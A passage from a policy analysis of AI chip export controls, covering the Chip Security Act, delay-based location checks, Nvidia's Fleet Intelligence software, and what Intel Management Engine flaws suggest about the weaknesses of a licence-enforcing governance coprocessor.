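Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose the bill. Transformer explains that the company sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because it could lose market share if either made foreign customers distrust its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its claims about how much smuggling there is and what can be done about it,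 though that interest doesn't make Reber's technical argument wrong.

### The Clipper Chip comparison

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA designed to encrypt telephone calls and the US government introduced in 1993. The encryption was strong, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. This arrangement is called key escrow. Few people bought telephones with the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

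Reber says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the Clipper system, that it created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that the government backdoor undermined users' confidence. The loss of confidence is the most relevant to Nvidia, because foreign buyers of AI chips may eventually have alternatives to Nvidia, just as telephone buyers had alternatives to Clipper.

The best-known technical flaw fits his argument less well. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the data that identified their chip to investigators, and so keep the strong encryption without giving the government a way in. The flaw let owners escape the control, as a smuggler would try to do with an AI chip, but it did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. A kill switch might likewise fail against the people it is aimed at while still worrying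 honest customers.

The comparison is weakest for location checks. Clipper would have given the government the contents of private calls, but a location check shows only roughly where a chip is. The check doesn't expose the data on the chip or let anyone turn the chip off.

### How location checks work without a kill switch

The publication Transformer answers Reber by pointing out that location checks based on delay need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that officials can time a chip's response to rule out that the chip is farther away than it should be.

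If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Shenzhen, where the New York Times found vendors openly selling Nvidia's H100 chips, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

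A slow answer proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy networks add delay. A chip in the right place can therefore look farther away than it is, so the server needs to be fairly close to rule out other countries. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It thinks the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. These sums are small for Nvidia, but the estimates come from researchers who support the idea.

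GPS is more precise than delay measurements, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside most data centres and are easy to fake. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of delay measurements at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show that a chip is in the right building.

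Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would not work and would do harm. He says that smugglers could route location signals through proxies, that attackers could exploit the tracking system, and that the burden would fall on honest companies. The point about proxies is sound for software that estimates location from an internet address, but it is much weaker against methods that measure response delay, since a proxy only makes the response arrive later.

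Hoefer makes a better objection, that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its response time would be the same in both cases. Location checks can detect smuggled hardware, but not a Chinese company renting time on chips that never left their approved data centre. Commerce issued a separate rule about such rentals in November 2026.

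The supporters' reply also leaves a practical problem, because a smuggler whose chip can't be disabled can stop answering location checks and keep using it. The authorities would learn that the chip was missing and could refuse to let the buyer have more. That should deter a large cloud company, which will want the next generation of chips. But Grunewald says that smugglers usually buy through shell companies in third countries, and that these companies disappear afterwards. This is presumably why Foster wanted a boot lock as well as tracking.

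### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, news reports described Nvidia software that could help locate the company's chips. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it fitted Reber's description of acceptable tools. Nvidia calls the software Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

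The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. It reads measurements from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses these measurements and the communication delay to check whether the chips are where they should be. The program can only read data, so it cannot disable the chips.

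Customers can inspect the program's source code, which Intel never allowed for the ME. But anyone who controls the server can remove the program or never install it. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper chips, but it can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. With Hopper, Nvidia therefore has to trust the server's operator more.

### A lighter bill

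On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Earlier that month, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

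Accounts of the approved bill disagree about tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* quotes a statement from the House committee on China saying the bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off.

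The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) supports the second account, at least on tracking. It lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as mechanisms the Commerce Department might require. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that it still has all its chips, and involves no cryptography. The office expected Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

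The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that same month and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. It also calls the industry's demand for proof at global scale a catch-22, since nobody can supply that proof until somebody deploys the technology. A prototype shows that the method works, but not how often it would wrongly flag honest customers across hundreds of data centres. In any case, a company that could satisfy Commerce with audits would not have to rely on the new technology.

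In June, the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version of it to the yearly defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported data-centre AI chips to have some mechanism for verifying that nobody has illegally diverted them. The table compares his text with the original Senate bill.

| | Cotton, May 2025 | Huizenga, June 2026 |
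|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips must have | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, such as audits, attestations or delay-based checks |
| New hardware for location checks | Not addressed | Commerce is not directed to require it |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Commerce is not directed to require a kill switch or geofencing |
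| Further mechanisms after a study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver to protect US competitiveness | None | Yes, under certain conditions |

Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Huizenga's text also drops the specific instructions to study ways to modify smuggled chips and to check what chips compute, although Commerce could still study any other method it considered appropriate.

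The clause on kill switches provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require one. This does not clearly forbid Commerce to require one by its own choice, and another clause preserves any other enforcement powers Commerce has under export law. Only an outright ban would give customers a firm guarantee against kill switches.

### From optional to compulsory

In November 2026 Foster said that Nvidia had been less doubtful in private than its industry association was in public. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

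Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and the only witness to have spoken publicly, so his account calls for some caution, but it is plausible. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and by November the company was already offering software that did much of this, so feasibility was probably never its main objection.

A scandal also weakened Nvidia in Washington that month. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his return added momentum to the effort to put chip restrictions into the defence bill.

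On 30 November, three days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the tool would help with "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia would use the tool to verify the identity and location of chips during US government inspections, and would inspect customers' sites itself after delivery.

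The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. But Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, as Voltgrid News noted, and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

This undermines the distinction Reber drew in 2025, when he defended monitoring software because customers used it with their knowledge and consent. A neocloud in Malaysia will still know about Fleet Intelligence, but it will have to accept the software to do business with Nvidia. The software still cannot turn off a chip, so Nvidia has not reversed its rejection of kill switches. But it has accepted compulsory tracking for some customers without waiting for Congress to require it.

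By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Anonymous sources told Eastland that the bill had changed very little. She describes it as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The package had not yet been published, so the public could not check whether it still contained the clause on kill switches.

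## What the Intel cases predict for a governance coprocessor

Nobody sells an AI chip with a governance coprocessor, so there is no record of how one fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no functional prototypes exist. The ME's history is probably the closest substitute for such a record.

Few writers have compared the ME to a governance coprocessor. Petrie and Aarne mention it in one sentence as an existing processor used for anti-theft protection and "capability licensing", then point to open-source alternatives. Intel also lists a Capability Licensing Service among the engine's features, so licensing would not be entirely new to such a processor. Among the critics, Rohlf (2024) compares hardware governance to the copy protection on films and music. He mentions that Intel has tried turning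 hardware features on and off remotely in commercial products, but doesn't name the ME. NVIDIA uses the Clipper Chip, rather than the ME, as its cautionary example.

The predictions below are untested inferences from Intel's history. A strong prediction should hold for almost any design, a conditional one depends on a choice the designers can still make, and a weak one has little support from Intel's case.

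### A coprocessor with a 30-day licence

Suppose that every data-centre AI chip has a small coprocessor that slows the chip down unless it has a valid 30-day licence. The manufacturer signs the coprocessor's firmware and a regulator signs the licences, as in Petrie's design. The coprocessor works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the coprocessor starts from its boot ROM and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
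2. The firmware reads a licence file that the owner has copied onto the server. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity number and the lowest firmware version the regulator accepts.
3. If the licence is valid, the coprocessor records it as used and lets the chip run at full speed for 5.2 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles. That is 30 days at two billion cycles a second.
4. Without a valid licence, the coprocessor holds the chip at a tenth of its full speed.

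Slowing a chip is milder than stopping it. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. The paper is mostly about AI models that misbehave on the chips running them, but its point applies to licensing too. Nvidia set a partial precedent in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

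Slowing just one chip among 10,000 could still hold back a whole training job until someone removed it, because chips that train a model together usually wait for one another at each step.

Petrie suggests using one fuse to record each used licence. A chip that ran without interruption for five years would then need only 61 fuses, but a chip that restarted every week, losing the rest of its licence each time, would need 260, which may be more than it has free. The example therefore assumes that the coprocessor has a small, secure, rewritable memory.

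### A simple mistake in the licence check

The AMT login flaw let in anyone who sent an empty answer. Vassilios Ververis had already bypassed AMT's authorisation in 2010 through a mode meant for automatic setup. Ermolov and Goryachy recount this in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* and describe AMT as a large module with a huge number of network protocols and a lot of old code.

A licence check could contain much the same mistake. If the firmware took the length of the signature from the licence file, an owner could set the length to zero and write licences without the regulator's key.

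A mistake like this would be cheap to exploit on a large scale. If finding it costs F and using it on one chip costs c, freeing N chips costs F + cN, or F/N + c per chip. With a software flaw, c is close to zero. If finding the flaw cost $1 million, freeing 10,000 chips would cost about $100 per chip, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Rohlf makes the same point and wants a design that forces the attacker to extract a different key from every chip with custom hardware, so that the total cost rises at least in proportion to the number of chips.

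The designers could avoid the AMT mistake by giving every licence the same fixed size and verifying the signature over the whole file before reading anything in it. They could also prove mathematically that the firmware never accepts a licence without a valid signature. Such a proof would be very hard for a program as large as AMT but is realistic for a short one. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on some of Nvidia's existing microcontrollers appears to have been through this kind of proof. The prediction that a simple mistake will let owners escape licensing therefore depends on how much code the designers put in the check.

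The Intel cases are only weak evidence that attackers will take over the coprocessor from the internet, as they could with AMT. AMT has to listen on the network to do its job, but the coprocessor doesn't, because its licence can arrive as a file.

A mistake could also make the coprocessor reject valid licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* accepts that flaws in its security blocks could stop legitimate use, and relies on standard methods of testing chip components to limit the risk. The AMT flaw doesn't show how often this would happen, because that check failed by letting unauthorised users in.

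### A flaw in the code that must run first

The HAP bit did not protect against the flaw in BUP, because BUP had to run before the engine could halt. The licence check likewise has to run before the chip reaches full speed, so an honest owner could not turn it off while waiting for a fix. This prediction is strong because it follows from the coprocessor's purpose.

The licence coprocessor would also have an input that its designers could not remove. Intel could have signed the settings file that BUP mishandled, so that an attacker would have needed Intel's key to change it. But the owner of an AI chip supplies the licence file, and the firmware has to process that file to check its signature.

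An owner can also attack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as the boot code checks the signature. On a chip without protection, the check can wrongly pass. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

If the flaw were in the boot ROM, the manufacturer could not repair it in chips already sold. After Positive Technologies publicised the ME's boot ROM flaw in 2020, IT Pro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw* reported that concerned users would have to replace their processors. An owner trying to escape licensing would instead keep the flawed chip.

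How much an attacker gains depends on the coprocessor's access to the rest of the chip. Control of BUP gave the researchers control of almost the whole computer. If a governance coprocessor could only change the chip's speed, a smuggler who broke into it could run the chip at full speed but could not read anyone's data. If it could also read the chip's memory, as some versions of FlexHEG would, a rival who broke into it might copy an AI model worth far more than the chip.

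### Old firmware with a valid signature

Intel fixed the flaw in BUP, but an attacker with access to the flash chip could put the old version back. The minimum firmware version in the example licence does not prevent this by itself, because an owner who can bypass the licence check can bypass the version requirement too.

The boot ROM therefore has to enforce a minimum firmware version, stored in the chip's fuses, before any firmware runs, as Intel's hardware anti-rollback does. This would not help with a smuggled chip that never received the fix, because nothing would have raised its minimum version.

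Petrie's proposed signed report of the minimum firmware version would have to come from code that the flawed firmware could not influence. Even then, only owners who still wanted licences would have to send one. The prediction that old firmware will remain usable is strong for smuggled chips but, if the fuses and reports work, weak for chips whose owners keep renewing their licences.

### An exemption for favoured customers

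Intel created the HAP bit for a customer evaluating a government programme and did not tell ordinary owners about it. If a government required licences on AI chips, its own armed forces and allied governments would soon ask for a similar way to disable the coprocessor.

Companies would also have a respectable reason to ask for a way to override the limit, since 50,000 chips in a data centre might slow down within a few days if the regulator's licensing system failed. When the HAP bit became public, Satya Gupta of the security company Virsec told SearchSecurity (*Intel kill switch code indicates connection to NSA*, 2017) that it was "almost inevitable" for any technology to have a reboot function in case all else fails. The HAP bit is not really a reboot function, but Gupta is probably right that engineers like to leave themselves a way to recover.

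The prediction that somebody will get an exemption is strong. Whether the public knows about it is conditional on how the designers build it.

A single setting that turned off the licence check on any chip would be the worst way to exempt customers. The HAP bit did not stay secret, and a smuggler who learned of a similar setting could unlock every chip that had it. It would be safer to give exempt customers ordinary licences with a longer term, each valid for one chip, so that a leaked licence would unlock only that chip.

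The regulator could also record every licence in a public log whose entries nobody can alter. Engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense propose this kind of log for server firmware packages in a talk listed by CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs. The log could show how many long licences existed without revealing where the chips were, but it would not reveal an exemption that the manufacturer had hidden in the firmware.

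### A flaw that takes 146 days to fix

The 146 days between the report of the BUP flaw and Intel's advisory would cover nearly five licence periods of 30 days each.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the licence check and the manufacturer publishes the fix 146 days later. During that time, the regulator would have to renew each honest owner's licence four times, for firmware the manufacturer knew was faulty. Refusing to renew would make things worse, because anyone using the flaw would no longer need a licence, so the refusal would slow only the owners who obeyed the rules.

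In those 146 days, someone who had found the flaw independently could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, if each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40 per cent of that in practice. This is about half the 10²⁶ limit that Petrie and Aarne use as an example.

Once the fix existed, forced updates like those CNAS proposes would work much better than Intel's system did. In the example, the regulator would require the new version in the next licence, so every licensed chip would have it by day 176 unless its owner had saved up licences. The prediction that many chips will go unpatched for years is therefore weak for chips that stay in the licensing system.

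A faulty update would also reach every licensed chip within 30 days. The regulator could require each update on a small share of chips first, but that would leave the others exposed for longer.

The delay in fixing a governance coprocessor could be shorter or longer than Intel's 146 days. The maker of one small coprocessor with a few hundred large customers would have less to review and distribute than Intel did, and might need only weeks. But if several governments had to sign each new version, as FlexHEG allows, the fix could take longer than Intel's did.

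### Secrecy and suspicion

China became suspicious of Nvidia's H20 before anyone had built a governance coprocessor. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the Chinese regulator attributed its claims to unnamed American security experts and demanded documentation from Nvidia.

If a closed coprocessor really could slow the chip, accusations like this would be partly true, and the manufacturer would find the rest much harder to deny than Intel did. The Intel cases strongly support the prediction that a closed design would cause suspicion.

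Documentation would answer some objections to a governance coprocessor. The CAIS Action Fund defends location checks by defining a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and a fully documented licence check would not be a backdoor by that definition. But the check would still let a regulator, possibly a foreign one, slow the owner's chips, and documentation would not reassure a buyer who objects to that power.

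Secrecy would also do little to protect the coprocessor. Rohlf expects that a hostile state could extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and would probably try to steal the source code too. Intel's unpublished compression tables delayed the study of ME 11 by only a couple of years.

### What open-source designs can prove

Two projects publish designs for security processors that a governance coprocessor could build on. OpenTitan, developed by Google and the non-profit lowRISC, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which Microsoft set up in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia, is a smaller block that manufacturers build into their own chips. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said in the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* that low-level hardware security needed to be more transparent and consistent.

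Caliptra is the closer match because it is meant for data-centre devices, including GPUs. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the project publishes the specification, the firmware and the source code that describes the circuits. A suspicious customer can therefore begin by reading these, whereas researchers had to break into the ME to get a copy of its boot ROM.

The project also publishes much of its testing. Google, Microsoft and lowRISC helped extend the tests for version 2.2 to the encryption circuits, the random number generator and the processor core. This work used randomly generated inputs and a record of which functions the tests had covered. It should catch many mistakes like the one in AMT, though tests cannot show that none remain.

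Outsiders can contribute to Caliptra and attend its meetings, but the four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese customer could therefore check the design but would have no vote on it.

Version 2.1 added a way for owners to endorse the code their devices run. EFF would probably have welcomed this in the ME. A governance coprocessor could require the owner's approval in addition to the manufacturer's signature, so that nobody could secretly install a malicious update. But the owner could then block an update that fixed a hole in the licence check.

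These designs are harder to find in finished products. The 2026 CHIPS Alliance programme lists Caliptra talks by staff of AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, but no product on sale that contains Caliptra. Axiado, which sells security chips for servers, says it has demonstrated its version of Caliptra with two generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. Google has named Chromebook laptops as an early use of OpenTitan. Neither project is designed to slow AI chips or check licences, so a governance coprocessor would need additional code, which auditors would also have to examine.

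Published source also leaves several things about a finished chip unproved:

- The circuits may differ from the published design, because the manufacturer has to turn the source code into a physical layout and a factory has to make it.
- Another, closed processor on the same chip may have its own way of slowing it.
- The firmware on a particular chip may not be the published version.
- Someone may have copied the secret keys when the factory installed them.

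*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* says that outsiders' trust depends on a detailed investigation of the design, manufacturing and installation of keys. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), the security of today's trusted execution environments, the protected areas of ordinary processors, depends on the assumption that the manufacturer is honest.

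Petrie and Aarne would compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered, scanning n chips finds at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming that a scan always reveals the change. With 1 per cent altered, 300 scans give a 95 per cent chance. But if the manufacturer altered a single chip out of 100,000, 300 scans would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Scans are therefore good evidence that nobody can disable a whole country's chips through altered hardware, but poor evidence against the targeted attack that Rutkowska feared with the ME.

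The rules could also run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne note that auditors could examine the published configuration, and that the chip's uniform structure might make hidden changes easier to spot. The user could switch between configurations that do the same job, so a dishonest factory would not know in advance where to put a hidden circuit.

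A governance coprocessor could have public source code, but it would probably still depend on an enclosure whose workings the manufacturer kept secret. The makers of the most secure enclosures reveal little about how they detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne explain that such secrecy is common because attackers have the advantage in hardware security.

### Where the comparison fails

The ME is mostly supposed to protect the computer's owner from other people, with copy-protected video as the main exception. In most of Intel's cases, the owner and Intel both wanted the flaw fixed. A governance coprocessor may have to protect its rules from the owner. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including a company that is merely evading regulations. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings.

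EFF's main remedy, an off switch for the owner, therefore doesn't carry over to a governance coprocessor. It is a sensible demand when the owner bears the risk, but a smuggler would use it to turn the coprocessor off. EFF's other demands carry over better. A governance coprocessor could have full documentation, firmware that customers can audit and only the modules it needs, and none of this would let an owner escape the licence.

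Intel's severity scores would also be a poor guide to how serious a flaw would be in a governance coprocessor. Intel scored the AMT login flaw well above the boot ROM flaw. For a licensing scheme, the boot ROM flaw would be much more serious, because the owner has unlimited physical access from the start and the manufacturer could never fully repair the chips.

Intel's record may understate how often people would attack a governance coprocessor, because most intruders had no need to break into the ME, whereas an owner who wants full speed without a licence has to defeat the coprocessor. CNAS compares such a coprocessor to the iPhone's Secure Enclave, but Rohlf replies that defeating export controls would be worth far more than unlocking a phone. He thinks designers should assume that an adversary will find and use any flaw.

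Other differences favour the governance coprocessor. There are far fewer AI chips than PCs, and most of them are in data centres, where professional staff can install updates and inspectors can count the hardware. Seals that reveal tampering might be enough there. Petrie and Aarne concede that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. These advantages disappear when a chip is smuggled out of the data centre.

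The coprocessor could also be much simpler than the ME. Hasarfaty and Moyal list overclocking, copy protection and remote management among the ME's duties. A licence check needs none of these, nor any access to the network, the screen or the AI model's data. With less code and fewer powers, the coprocessor should have fewer flaws, and each flaw should do less harm.

That simplicity might not last. Intel gave the ME new jobs because it was already in every machine, and a regulator could add jobs to a governance coprocessor for the same reason. Some proposals call for a less specialized coprocessor from the start. Petrie and Aarne want the FlexHEG processor to run general-purpose programs so that governments can agree on new rules later, and CNAS describes its module as a flexible platform for different governance mechanisms. Each new rule would add code to the most trusted part of the chip.

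The coprocessor would also have to be on nearly every powerful AI chip. Rohlf warns that if some capable GPUs lack it, an adversary will use those. Intel could have sold processors without the ME, as Purism asked, without making anyone else's computer less secure. A regulator could not allow such exceptions as freely, because every chip sold without the coprocessor would be a way around the licence.
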